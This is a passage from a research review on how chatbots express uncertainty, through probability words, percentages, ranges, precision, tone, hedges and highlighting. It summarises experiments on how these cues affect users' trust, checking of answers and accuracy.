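Adding a word to a numeric likelihood may help little. Mandel and Irwin found that a word combined with a range produced no more agreement than the range alone. The word can also mislead readers. In a study of cancer treatment that Dhami and Mandel cite, patients who read that a side effect was "common" alongside its frequency estimated the risk as higher than those who saw only the frequency. Ranges also cause problems because readers can't tell how sure the writer is that the true value lies inside them.

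### Evidence in favour of words

In *The Metacognitive Sensitivity of Verbal Expressions of Confidence in a Perceptual Decision* (2026), people made a choice based on what they perceived and reported their confidence either in words, such as "very likely", or in numbers, such as "80% certainty". The words separated right choices from wrong ones more reliably than the numbers did, which challenges the assumption that numbers carry more information. In a second task, people could revise their answers after seeing a partner's choice and confidence, and words and numbers helped them equally.

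The first result is about the speaker, while most of Dhami and Mandel's evidence is about the reader. People may be better at judging whether they are "very" or "fairly" sure than whether they are 80% or 70% sure, so asking them for a number could add noise. Words might not have this advantage for chatbots, which can calculate a number without having to convert a feeling into one.

The second result fits less well with the case for numbers, because words were vaguer but no less useful to a partner. This is possibly because the partner mainly needed to know which of the two was more confident, and people broadly agree on the order of probability words even when they disagree on what each one means. Words may be less useful to someone deciding whether to pay for a precaution, who needs to know the actual risk.

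### What chatbots mean by "likely"

Readers can also misunderstand a chatbot because it uses words differently than they do. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to rate each of 11 expressions from 0 to 100, and compared the averages with those from the older synthesis of human studies. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, and their ratings matched people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The widest gap was for "possible", which the models rated at about 51% and people at 37%.

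The models also gave higher numbers than people for "unlikely", "improbable", "likely" and "probable". The gap was about two points larger for the two negative words, but Petridis and colleagues consider this difference only suggestive. The models still gave higher numbers than people when asked to explain their answers.

Mayank Kejriwal and colleagues at the University of Southern California found a similar pattern in older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, published by Kejriwal's institute, Ballon (2026) reports that the models differed from people on 13 of 17 phrases. The gap was largest for mid-range words such as "likely" and "probable". People took "likely" to mean roughly a two-thirds chance, while GPT-4 often put it closer to four-fifths. In *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026), Kejriwal writes that people and models also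 differ sharply on "maybe".

The two projects found the largest gaps between models and people on different words. They also tested different models, and Petridis and colleagues presented the words alone, while Kejriwal's team placed the phrases in sentences and longer passages. Both found that models attach higher probabilities than people do to at least some common words. If a chatbot describes a 30% risk as "unlikely" and the reader takes that to mean 20%, the reader will underestimate the risk.

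These gaps are smaller than the differences among readers. Adjusting a chatbot's vocabulary to suit the average person might correct a shift of up to about 15 percentage points, but it would not reduce the difference between someone who takes "possible" to mean 17% and someone who takes it to mean 89%.

Asking a model to translate a word into a number is also an indirect test of what it means by that word in an answer. Petridis and colleagues tested this slightly more directly by giving each model a number, asking for a word to describe it, and then asking in a separate query what number the word stood for. On average, GPT-5.5's second number was within 4.5 points of the original, and Claude Opus 4.5's was within 6.6. GPT-5.4 nano and three small open models were off by more than 26 points, worse than if they had always answered 50. The larger models therefore use these words fairly consistently,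 but the test doesn't measure whether their stated confidence is accurate.

Chatbots also interpret other people's words, for instance when they summarise a doctor's letter. Petridis and colleagues cite a finding by Belem and others that models assign a higher probability to the same phrase when it accompanies a statement they treat as true. People do this too, but much less. A chatbot's summary could therefore make a doctor's "unlikely" sound stronger or weaker to the patient.

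### What users make of "85% confident"

A percentage is less vague than "likely", but readers still need to know what it is a percentage of. Warren and colleagues, most of them then at Meta, explored this in interviews with eight regular AI users aged 16 to 29. They showed the participants mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects. Some mock-ups described the chatbot's confidence as high or low, and others gave it as 85% or 30%.

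All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched interpretations during their interviews.

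Each interpretation affects whether the user has a reason to check the answer. Someone who thinks 85% of the answer is right might look for the faulty part, while someone who thinks the chatbot has verified everything has no reason to look.

Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels, especially for health questions, but some found percentages vague because nothing explained how the chatbot had calculated them. Interviewees also wanted sources, ideally with the relevant passage quoted, so they could judge the evidence.

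Warren and colleagues then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. All but 39 said they checked chatbots' answers at least some of the time, but only 14 said they always did. They mostly searched online or looked at the sources. Asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots were among the least common methods. Yet 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident about a health question, compared with 59% for everyday questions. Respondents were describing their own habits and may have made them sound better than they are.

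The experiment had 5,151 participants, again American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each saw a screenshot of a question and answer about caring for a snake plant, calculating the acceleration of a block, or dosing labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. The wrong answer about labetalol, for example, gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

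One group saw the answer with no indicator. The others saw one of the following with it:

- a label giving high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- source icons and a sentence that suggested high or low confidence

The group with no indicator was an imperfect control for unqualified answers, because every answer about labetalol included advice to consult a healthcare professional.

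People who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.62 for those who saw low confidence. This difference is only about a sixth of a standard deviation, and it did not vary detectably between the formats. If people had taken 85% and 30% as the chances that the answer was right, their ratings would probably have differed much more. Even so, the indicators affected ratings about as much as the answer's actual correctness did, since right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62 among the same participants.

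Warren and colleagues attached both levels of confidence to right and wrong answers alike, so the indicators could not help people tell which answers were wrong. The experiment tested how much people believe an indicator. Testing whether a reliable indicator improves their judgement would require a different design, with low confidence mostly on wrong answers.

The type of indicator made little difference to trust. People who saw labels or source icons trusted the chatbot slightly more than those who saw percentages, but no indicator reliably raised or lowered trust compared with the unqualified answer. The lower trust with percentages is surprising because most interviewees preferred them. "30%" may sound worse than "low confidence", which lets the reader imagine a higher number.

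Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the differences between indicators disappeared, and correctness had a very large effect on trust. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. It fell most when the wrong answer had come with high confidence. This may be partly because high confidence had made people's first impressions more favourable, so their trust started higher.

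Because confident errors reduce trust the most, Warren and colleagues suggest that chatbots may do better to err on the side of low confidence. This might protect a chatbot's reputation, but it would make its stated confidence less accurate. Users who applied the cost-loss rule to understated figures would check answers and take precautions more often than was worthwhile for them.

People rated the medical answers as less accurate than the others and trusted the chatbot less when it gave medical answers, whichever confidence indicator they saw. Warren and colleagues say the indicators seemed to have weaker effects on medical questions, where users most want them. The evidence for a difference between topics is weak, because the effect of high or low confidence on accuracy ratings did not vary significantly by topic.

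All of these results are ratings of a single screenshot. Participants didn't have to act on the answer and had no reason to look anything up. We can't tell from a difference of 0.15 points in perceived accuracy whether someone who was about to take labetalol would have checked the dose after seeing "30%".

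## How ranges, precise figures and a confident tone affect advice-taking

A chatbot can show doubt through the precision of its figures and its tone, even without a probability word or a percentage. If someone asks how many people live in a town, it could answer "23,417", "about 23,000" or "between 20,000 and 30,000", and it could sound sure or unsure of any of these.

Most research on precision and tone concerns human advisers and statistical models. It usually compares narrow ranges with wide ones, confident advisers with hesitant ones, or graded answers with unqualified ones. A wide range given without expressing doubt is the closest this research comes to a strictly scoped answer.

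### Accuracy against informativeness

A broad answer is more likely to be right than a precise one, but it is less useful. Yaniv and Foster (1995) described this trade-off between accuracy and informativeness in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*.

Suppose three people try to date the first transatlantic flight, which took place in 1919. All three have the same best guess, 1925, but they state it with different degrees of precision.

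| Answer | Width | Contains 1919? | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1900 and 1950 | 50 years | Yes | 0.12 |
| In the 1920s | 10 years | No | 0.6 |
| 1925 | 1 year | No | 6 |

The last column follows a measure from a later paper by Yaniv and Foster (1997), *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*:

error ratio = |true answer − best guess| / width of the range

All three people are off by six years, but the ratio is higher for those who claimed more precision. If listeners cared only about this ratio, they would always prefer the widest range. Yaniv and Foster propose that listeners weigh the ratio against the width of the range, accepting some error to get a more informative answer.

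In one study, people compared two estimates of the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300". They knew the correct number was 159, which only the second range contains, but 90% said the first estimate was better.

This preference makes some sense. The midpoint of the narrow range is 14 away from the truth and the midpoint of the wide one is 16 away, so the narrow range was also the slightly better guess. Someone ordering a nameplate for each country would be nine short if they went by "140–150" and ordered 150, but "50–300" would give them little idea how many to order.

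The result still counts against scoped answers that avoid errors by being vague. But the participants could see how small the error was, which a chatbot user can't, and they only had to judge the estimates, not act on them. A small error can also do harm when the question is about a limit. If a patient can safely take at most four tablets a day, an answer of "five or six" is dangerous even though it is close.

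### How speakers choose a grain size

In their 1997 paper, Yaniv and Foster gave 42 general knowledge questions to three groups of about 44 people. The first group answered as if a friend had asked, and could choose from several levels of precision. The second gave ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answer. The third gave a best guess and said how far off it might be.

The 95% ranges contained the right answer only 43% of the time. A typical participant would have needed ranges 17 times as wide to reach 95%. People asked for 95% ranges did not give detectably wider ones than the other two groups, whose ranges contained the answer 55% and 45% of the time.

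People who gave a wider range for a question also tended to be further from the truth on it, so the widths were still informative. Someone who named a particular decade was usually within two decades of the right date. Yaniv and Foster suggest that people tend to give narrow answers because listeners appreciate an informative answer immediately but only discover later whether it was right.

To give accurate 95% ranges, a chatbot would have to make them far wider than the ranges people give. Users accustomed to human ranges might conclude that the chatbot knows less than a person would.

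Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) studied what people do when they know too little to be both confident and informative. In an earlier model by Goldsmith and Asher Koriat, people give the most precise answer they are sufficiently sure of. Ackerman and Goldsmith added the requirement that the answer be informative enough. Someone who roughly remembers when an event happened might meet both requirements with "the 1990s". Someone who barely remembers might be sure only of "the twentieth century", which is too vague to be worth saying.

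People in this position often gave a more precise answer than their confidence justified, even though they could choose any level of precision. The option to say "don't know" let them avoid this conflict. This suggests that if a chatbot learns to answer as people do and must always answer, it will be most likely to be too precise when it has the least information.

*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) addresses the same problem in chatbots. Its evaluation labels each answer as correct, incorrect or an abstention, so it has no category for the kind of answer most of Yaniv and Foster's participants preferred, which is informative but slightly wrong.

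### Precision as a sign of knowledge

People also treat precision as a clue to how much the speaker knows. Ulmer and colleagues explain that listeners usually take a round number such as 50 as approximate and one such as 52 as exact. Rounding 52 to "50" is normally acceptable, but reporting 50 as "52" can seem misleading. Speakers use round numbers when they don't know the exact value or when the listener doesn't need it. In the second case, an exact figure can seem pedantic.

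Precision can be a reasonable clue to a human expert's knowledge and effort. *Forecast Uncertainty and Forecast Precision* cites research finding that financial analysts who gave round forecasts of company earnings tended to be less informed and to put in less effort.

But in the experiments reported in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011), people selling advice claimed more certainty than they should have, and this helped them sell it. They became even more overconfident when they had to compete with other sellers.

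An exact figure may be least reliable as a sign of knowledge when it comes from a chatbot. A person who says "23,417" has probably looked the number up, but a language model can produce an exact number as easily as a round one, whether or not it has any basis for it.

### Confidence as a sign of competence

Price and Stone (2004) argue in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* that people use a "confidence heuristic", assuming that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. In three experiments, students compared two fictional financial advisers who had estimated how likely various shares were to rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, and the other gave more extreme probabilities than the results justified. The students tended to prefer the overconfident one. In the third experiment, the adviser's confidence also affected how many correct forecasts the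 students thought the adviser had made.

This preference can reverse when people notice a mistake. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) asked people to judge two witnesses to a car accident. According to the magazine The Psychologist, participants found the confident witness more credible at first, but favored the less confident one after learning that both had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day. In a 2008 follow-up, Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun concluded that people assume confidence is a sign of accuracy until they have evidence about the particular speaker.

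Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested how much this depends on people finding out whether the adviser was right. Participants estimated people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, before and after seeing an adviser's estimate. The adviser named a ten-pound range and was either about 95% or about 30% confident in it. Each adviser was either right about all five photographs or wrong about all five. Both kinds of advice were graded, so the experiment did not test unqualified or scoped answers.

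One group of participants learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right. A second group could find out by giving up a lottery ticket, and a third never found out. The table shows the average weight of advice, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted).

| Feedback on the adviser | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For a lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |
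| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

When people got free feedback, they mainly followed the advisers who had been right, and the difference in influence between confident and unsure advisers was not statistically significant. Without feedback, they followed the confident advisers much more, whether or not those advisers were right.

Advisers' confidence discouraged people from paying for feedback that would have exposed a bad adviser. Among people who could buy feedback, 35% of those with a confident adviser did so at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unsure adviser.

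It makes sense to follow someone who is 95% sure more than someone who is 30% sure, if their confidence is usually justified. In this experiment it wasn't, and people without feedback had no way to tell. Chatbot users often can't tell either, or have to spend time searching to find out.

With free feedback, people rated advisers who had been confident and wrong as less credible than those who had been unsure and wrong, but they did not follow the confident advisers' advice detectably less. A chatbot's confident errors could therefore damage its reputation more than they reduce users' reliance on it.

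### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, distinguish between advisers who are unsure of themselves ("I'm not sure, but I think the Cubs will win") and advisers who speak confidently about an uncertain event ("there is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win"). Price and Stone's results seem to suggest that an adviser who admits doubt will lose influence, but Gaertig and Simmons argue that this conclusion confuses the two.

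Their 11 studies had 4,806 participants, most of whom predicted the results of sports matches. The advice was always good, because it came from betting markets. The results for each wording come from Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) and *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post that quotes the paper at length. The table compares each wording with the same advice stated flatly, such as "The Chicago Cubs will win this game" or a single score.

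| Wording | Rating compared with flat advice |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but I think…" | Lower |
| "…will probably win" | Lower |
| "I am 57% confident that…" | About the same |
| "There is a 57% chance that…" | Higher |
| "There is about a 57% chance that…" | Higher |
| "Between 197 and 217 points" | No lower |

Participants were also no less likely to follow uncertain advice than certain advice. When they had to choose, more than 80% picked an adviser who gave probabilities, such as "about a 57% chance", over one who made flat predictions.

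"Probably" is an exception. People rated it lower even though it expresses doubt about the match, not about the adviser. They did not rate "more likely to win" lower, though it means nearly the same thing. Listeners may hear "probably" as a hedge.

*“I am certain” is less credible than “It is certain”* (2024) suggests by its title that how a speaker expresses complete certainty may matter too. The next section covers how chatbots' first-person hedges affect users.

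Gaertig and Simmons show that advisers needn't pretend to be certain, but not that any amount of uncertainty is harmless. In one laboratory study, people's preference for uncertain advice grew with the probability it gave. Sah and colleagues' unsure adviser, who was 30% confident, also lost influence, even though the doubt was expressed as a number. People are often right to follow weak advice less.

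### Adding a range to a best guess

The 2018 studies mostly measured people's opinions of the advice, whereas Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, measured how people used it. They ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who were paid for accuracy. Participants made a forecast and then saw an adviser's best guess, either alone or with a range. For one American football game, the adviser's best guess was a combined score of 45, and those shown a range also saw a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60.

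In most of the studies, people then chose whether to submit their own forecast or the adviser's. The adviser was a statistical model in ten studies and a person in two. The table shows some of the results.

| What people predicted | Chose the adviser's guess without a range | With a range |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball scores | 19% | 25% |
| Baseball hits, good advice | 51% | 50% |
| Baseball hits, random advice | 31% | 35% |
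| American football scores | 30% | 33% |
| Other people's preferences | 35% | 41% |

Adding a range made people follow the advice more in 11 of the 12 studies, and the increase was statistically significant in seven. The exception was the study in the second row, where the small fall was not significant. Adding a range therefore did not reduce the adviser's influence, but the average gain was only about three percentage points, so it had little effect on most people's choices.

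This is consistent with the United Nations result. Yaniv and Foster's wide range was the whole answer, so it was less informative than the narrow one. Gaertig and Simmons added a range to the best guess, so the advice lost no detail. A chatbot that replaced its best guess with a range might well lose influence.

### Why ranges persuade

Ranges seem to work partly by showing people when their own guess is far off. In one study, participants predicted in July 2020 how many Americans would have died of Covid-19 by 1 August. One model's forecast was 146,000, with a 95% chance that the number would fall between 140,000 and 158,000. A participant could see from this range that a guess of 150,000 was plausible and that 200,000 probably wasn't.

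Weight of advice was higher if people saw the range and their guess fell outside it (0.56, compared with 0.49 without the range), but lower if their guess fell inside it (0.37, compared with 0.43). Across the studies, ranges made advice more influential mainly among people whose guesses fell outside them. This is a sensible way to use a range, as long as the range is accurate.

In the study of other people's preferences, participants also rated the adviser's guesses as more accurate when they came with a range, although the guesses were identical.

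Both effects can give poor advice more influence. When the baseball advice was random, participants' own forecasts were better on average than the adviser's, but adding a range still made them choose the adviser's more often. In another study that compared good advice with random advice, people followed the good advice more, but the effect of adding a range did not differ detectably between the two.

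In the study of preferences, participants followed advice with a "95%" range as often as advice with a narrower "75%" range, and more often than advice with no range, even though both kinds of range contained the true value only about 60% of the time. The adviser's guess was equally likely to be exactly right, 5 too high, 5 too low, 11 too high or 11 too low. The "95%" ranges extended no more than 10 either side of the guess, so they missed the true value whenever the guess was off by 11.

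Gaertig and Simmons infer from this study that the amount of uncertainty may matter less than whether the adviser acknowledges it. The study doesn't really test this, because its 75% and 95% ranges expressed roughly the same uncertainty. A 95% range has to be wider than a 75% range around the same guess. To test whether people discount more uncertain advice, researchers would have to vary the width of the range while keeping the stated probability the same.

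All 12 studies were about matters nobody could know exactly at the time. A person may expect an honest adviser to be uncertain about a football score but be less forgiving of uncertainty about a drug interaction. Gaertig and Simmons acknowledge that patients may prefer experts who add a clear recommendation. Rude (2023) suggests that the type of uncertainty might explain why research on confidence and research on ranges reach different conclusions. Precise answers might be more credible when an expert could know the answer, and ranges more credible for matters of chance.

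The evidence that listeners make such fine distinctions is weak. Woo (2025), in *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking*, ran five experiments on whether advice works better when its wording suits the type of uncertainty, and found that people paid limited attention to the match. In three further experiments, people often became less confident in their own answer when the evidence was clear but the adviser agreed only hesitantly.

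### Advice from AI

Experiments with AI advisers suggest that the amount of uncertainty does affect trust. Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2025), in *Layers of Uncertainty*, asked 240 people to predict health insurance costs with help from an AI. Participants trusted the AI more when it showed low uncertainty than when it gave only a prediction, and less when it showed high uncertainty. Stating uncertainty can therefore raise trust in an AI on some questions and lower it on others, as it should if the information is accurate.

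Ranges can also affect reliance when they appear in an explanation rather than the answer. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested explanations of how an input would have to change for the AI to give a different result. Explanations that gave a range for the input raised reliance compared with no explanation, while the increase for those that gave a single value was not statistically significant. The benefit of ranges disappeared when participants couldn't see some key information about the case.

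The evidence on tone is less direct. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared language models with people who were paid to persuade others, and gives the models' confident style as a likely reason they were more persuasive. The models' messages were also much longer and more complex, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of confidence. As the questions went on, people became less willing to follow the models that argued for wrong answers, but kept following those that argued for right ones.

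Other studies also find that experience matters. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a helpful track record made language models more persuasive, but not human advisers. *Learning to Trust* (2026) estimates that people's trust in an overconfident AI changed more after a wrong answer than after a right one. As in Sah and colleagues' experiment, people could correct for misplaced confidence only once they had some evidence of how often an adviser's confidence was justified.

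## What hedges and marked passages do to agreement, checking and accuracy

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can often look it up, whereas people predicting football scores with an adviser's help could not. Doubt may therefore lead chatbot users either to reject an answer outright or to check it before deciding.

Most experiments on these effects compare graded answers with unqualified ones, and a few compare one kind of graded answer with another. None of the experiments below included a strictly scoped answer, although one came close by withholding the chatbot's conclusion.

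### Hedged answers to medical questions

Much later work builds on the experiment by Kim and colleagues with the hedge "I'm not sure, but". In July 2023 they asked Microsoft's Copilot in Bing yes-or-no medical questions that were too hard for most lay people, and kept four that it got right and four that it got wrong. That September, 404 American crowdworkers (after exclusions) answered the same eight questions and could use any source they liked.

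The control group saw the chatbot's answers without hedges. Two other groups saw hedges on half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like…"). A fourth group saw no AI answers. Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
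|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges made users agree with the AI less and answer more accurately. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects, and the differences from the control group were not statistically significant. Nearly all of the accuracy gain from first-person hedges came from questions the AI got wrong. The split between right and wrong AI answers comes from an exploratory analysis, and its figures don't average exactly to the overall accuracy.

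Hedges did not make the chatbot worth using in this experiment. People who saw first-person hedges still agreed with about half of the wrong answers. People without AI were at least as accurate, and spent less time per question than the control group (1.6 minutes against 2.1). This is unsurprising, since an AI that is right half the time is no more accurate than guessing on yes-or-no questions.

First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, much as people think less of human advisers who say they are unsure. The hedges hardly changed how people rated the system's competence and honesty.

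### Why lower agreement doesn't explain the gain

Because rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question gives the right one, a user's accuracy depends only on the two agreement rates and on p, the share of questions the AI gets right:

accuracy = p × (agreement when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (1 − agreement when the AI is wrong)

Suppose a hedge makes users 10 points less likely to agree with the AI, both when it is right and when it is wrong. If the AI is right half the time, users lose 5 points of accuracy on the questions it gets right and gain 5 on those it gets wrong, so their overall accuracy stays the same. If the AI is right 90% of the time, they lose 9 points and gain 1, for a net loss of 8.

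In Kim and colleagues' experiment p was 0.5, which reduces the formula to

accuracy = 0.5 + (agreement when the AI is right − agreement when it is wrong) / 2

People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers had first-person hedges. The gap between their rates of agreement with right and wrong answers grew from 21.5 points without hedges (88.5 − 67.0) to 38.0 with them (90.2 − 52.2). Accuracy could rise only if this gap widened, and half of the increase, about 8 points, is close to the 8.9-point gain in accuracy that Kim and colleagues measured.

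The hedges were random, so participants can't have used them to tell right answers from wrong ones. They must have got better at this through something they did themselves, such as reading more closely or checking elsewhere. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. In the two groups that saw hedges, 13 people wrote that the chatbot's uncertainty had led them to search, and 11 wrote that it had led them to consult the chatbot's links.

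In a simple model, people either accept the AI's answer, which is right 50% of the time, or do their own research, which is right 74% of the time, as in the group without AI. Research raises the chance of a right answer by 24 percentage points, so researching another 10% of all questions would raise overall accuracy by 2.4 points.

People in the first-person group reported searching on 27% of questions, compared with 19% in the control group, but the difference was not significant. On this model, the extra searches would account for only about 2 of the 8.9 points. The rest may have come from closer reading of the chatbot's answers and sources, or partly from chance differences between the groups.

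The two kinds of hedge also seem to have worked differently. When the AI was wrong, the control group gave the right answer 33% of the time. People who saw impersonal hedges were also right 33% of the time on unhedged answers, but 48% on hedged ones. People who saw first-person hedges were right 44% of the time on unhedged answers and 52% on hedged ones. Reading "I'm not sure" on some answers may have made them warier of the unhedged ones too.

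Their explanations fit this. In the first-person group, 21% attributed the doubt to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% in the impersonal group, where more people blamed conflicting information or a hard question. Someone who blames the AI has reason to question everything it produces, rather than only its answer to one hard question. Each of these groups had only about 90 people, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

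### What changes when the chatbot is usually right

Today's chatbots are much more accurate than the one in this experiment. The formula shows roughly how the same reactions would affect users' accuracy if the AI were right 90% of the time. The table gives the change in users' accuracy in percentage points, calculated from Kim and colleagues' figures.

| Comparison | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 90% of the time |
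|---|---|---|
| First-person group against control group | +8 | +3 |
| Impersonal group against control group | +4 | +1 |
| Hedged against unhedged answers, first-person group | +2 | −2 |
| Hedged against unhedged answers, impersonal group | +2 | −9 |

The comparisons with the control group stay positive because people in the hedge groups accepted right answers as often as the control group did. Within each group, people accepted fewer right answers when those answers had hedges, so those comparisons turn negative. The two approaches give opposite results for random hedging on an accurate chatbot, and the margins of error are too wide for either to be conclusive. In every case, though, users would be right between 80% and 89% of the time, compared with 90% if they accepted every answer.

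Checking can also make users less accurate. If people's own research is right 74% of the time and the chatbot is right 90% of the time, replacing its answers with their own lowers their accuracy by 16 percentage points on average. Users of an accurate chatbot benefit from checking only if they require good evidence before rejecting its answer, or if they mainly check the answers most likely to be wrong.

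A hedge can help with this if it appears mostly on weak answers. What matters then is how often the hedged answers are right, whatever the chatbot's overall record. If a hedge reduces agreement with right answers by R points and with wrong answers by W points, it improves accuracy when the share of hedged answers that are right is below

W / (R + W)

In the first-person group, R was 3.7 and W was 8.4, giving a break-even point of 69%. In the impersonal group, R was 11.7 and W was 15.2, giving a break-even point of 57%. On these figures, a chatbot that is right 90% of the time overall should hedge only on the minority of answers that are only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

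### Hedges that fall on wrong answers

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much the placement of hedges matters. They showed 210 people in Britain recordings of a puzzle game in which a human player describes a piece and an AI picks it out and places it. For each move, participants said whether, in the human player's place, they would accept it, undo it, ask the AI to explain, or give a clearer instruction. Their choices had no effect on the game.

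The AI picked the right piece only 36% of the time. When its messages were as vague as in the original recordings, people accepted 79% of right moves and 78% of wrong ones, so they could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The groups in the table all saw a precise description of the piece the AI had picked, and only the hedges differed between groups.

| Where the hedges were | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Gap (points) |
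|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 79% | 57% | 22 |
| On about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 37 |
| Where the model's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% | 10 |

Just describing the piece helped a lot, because people could compare the description with the instruction. Adding hedges to wrong moves cut acceptance of those moves by another 21 points, while acceptance of right moves fell only slightly and not statistically significantly. The experimenters used the correct answers to place the hedges, so no real chatbot could place them this well.

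The hedges based on the model's own uncertainty were closer to what a real system could produce. They lowered acceptance of right moves at least as much as wrong ones, and people became no better at telling the two apart. The gap between the two acceptance rates fell from 22 points to 10, but the drop was not statistically significant. Of these hedges, 69% fell on wrong moves, but 64% of all moves were wrong, so the hedges were hardly better placed than at random.

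Kim and colleagues' hedges were also random, yet their participants became more accurate. (Poelitz and colleagues say that experiment found no gain in accuracy, which doesn't match its figures.) The most likely reason for the difference is that Kim and colleagues' participants could look things up, while those judging the puzzle could only reread the conversation. To improve decisions, a hedge has to appear mostly on wrong answers or prompt people to check in a way that can reveal the mistake.

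### Warnings when people can't look up the answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, chose questions people couldn't look up. Their 400 participants each answered two questions from the LSAT law school test and estimated how many chickpeas and jellybeans were in photographs of two jars. They answered before and after seeing advice from the language model GPT-4o, and could earn a bonus for accuracy both times. Each piece of advice was randomly chosen to be good or bad.

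A control group saw plain advice. The others saw one of three versions:

- the same advice with a disclaimer about relying on it
- the same advice with the model's uncertain words highlighted
- an "implicit answer", which offered guidance towards the solution without stating it

These changes could reduce overreliance, but they generally also made people follow good advice less. Only the disclaimer improved people's choices about when to follow the advice, and only on the LSAT questions. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and gave people a worse opinion of the advice. In some conditions, people gained more confidence after wrongly accepting or rejecting advice than after choosing well.

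A disclaimer on every answer doesn't show which answers are wrong, so it can help only if people can find that out themselves. This may be why it worked on the LSAT questions but not on the jars. An LSAT passage contains everything a careful reader needs to find the flaw in an argument about it, but nobody can count the beans hidden in the middle of a jar.

The implicit answer is the closest of these to a strictly scoped one because it left out the conclusion. It differs in that the conclusion was left out to make people think, however well supported it was. It made people better on both tasks at sticking with their own answer when they should, but they needed significantly more time.

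LSAT questions also have five options, which makes rejecting an answer less useful than it is on a yes-or-no question. The second term of the accuracy formula has to include the chance that someone who rejects a wrong answer then finds the right one:

accuracy = p × (agreement when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (1 − agreement when it is wrong) × (chance of finding the right answer)

If people who reject a wrong answer guess among the other four options, they have a 25% chance of being right. A hedge that makes people 10 points less likely to agree with the AI, whether it is right or wrong, then lowers their accuracy by nearly 4 points even when the AI is right half the time.

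### How strong a hedge should be

The hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment were fairly strong. Xu, Song and Lee varied the strength with 156 people playing Codenames, a game in which players guess which words on a board a clue refers to. A language model gave them advice worded to express low, medium or high uncertainty. According to a summary of the study, medium uncertainty led to the highest trust, satisfaction and performance, whether the advice was more or less accurate.

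This suggests that mild wording such as "it could be" might avoid the loss of goodwill that "I'm not sure" caused. Such wording suits Codenames, where a clue often fits several words and a firm answer can seem out of place. But the comparison covered three strengths of wording, so it doesn't show that a medium hedge is better than an unqualified answer. Higher trust is also a mixed result when the model gives poor advice, as it did here.

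### Doubt marked inside an answer

A hedge at the start of a long answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. Some systems therefore mark individual words or claims.

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to work out which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. Some used a conventional search engine, and others used a search tool built on GPT-3.5, the best model the experimenters had access to in spring 2023. People with the AI tool finished faster and were about as accurate as the others when it was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. The tool tended, for instance, to give one Toyota's cargo space with the back seats up, although the question was about the space with them down.

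In a second experiment, some people saw the AI's answers highlighted in colours based on the model's confidence. They noticed substantially more errors and made better decisions than people who saw the same kind of answers without highlighting. The highlighting did not affect most other measures, including people's experience of the tool.

The task suited highlighting because each decision depended on a few figures, so a mark on one of them showed people exactly what to look up again. How well highlighting works also depends on which parts are marked. Spatharioti and colleagues cite earlier work on computer code by Vasconcelos and others, in which marking the parts programmers were likely to edit worked better than marking the parts the model had given a low probability.

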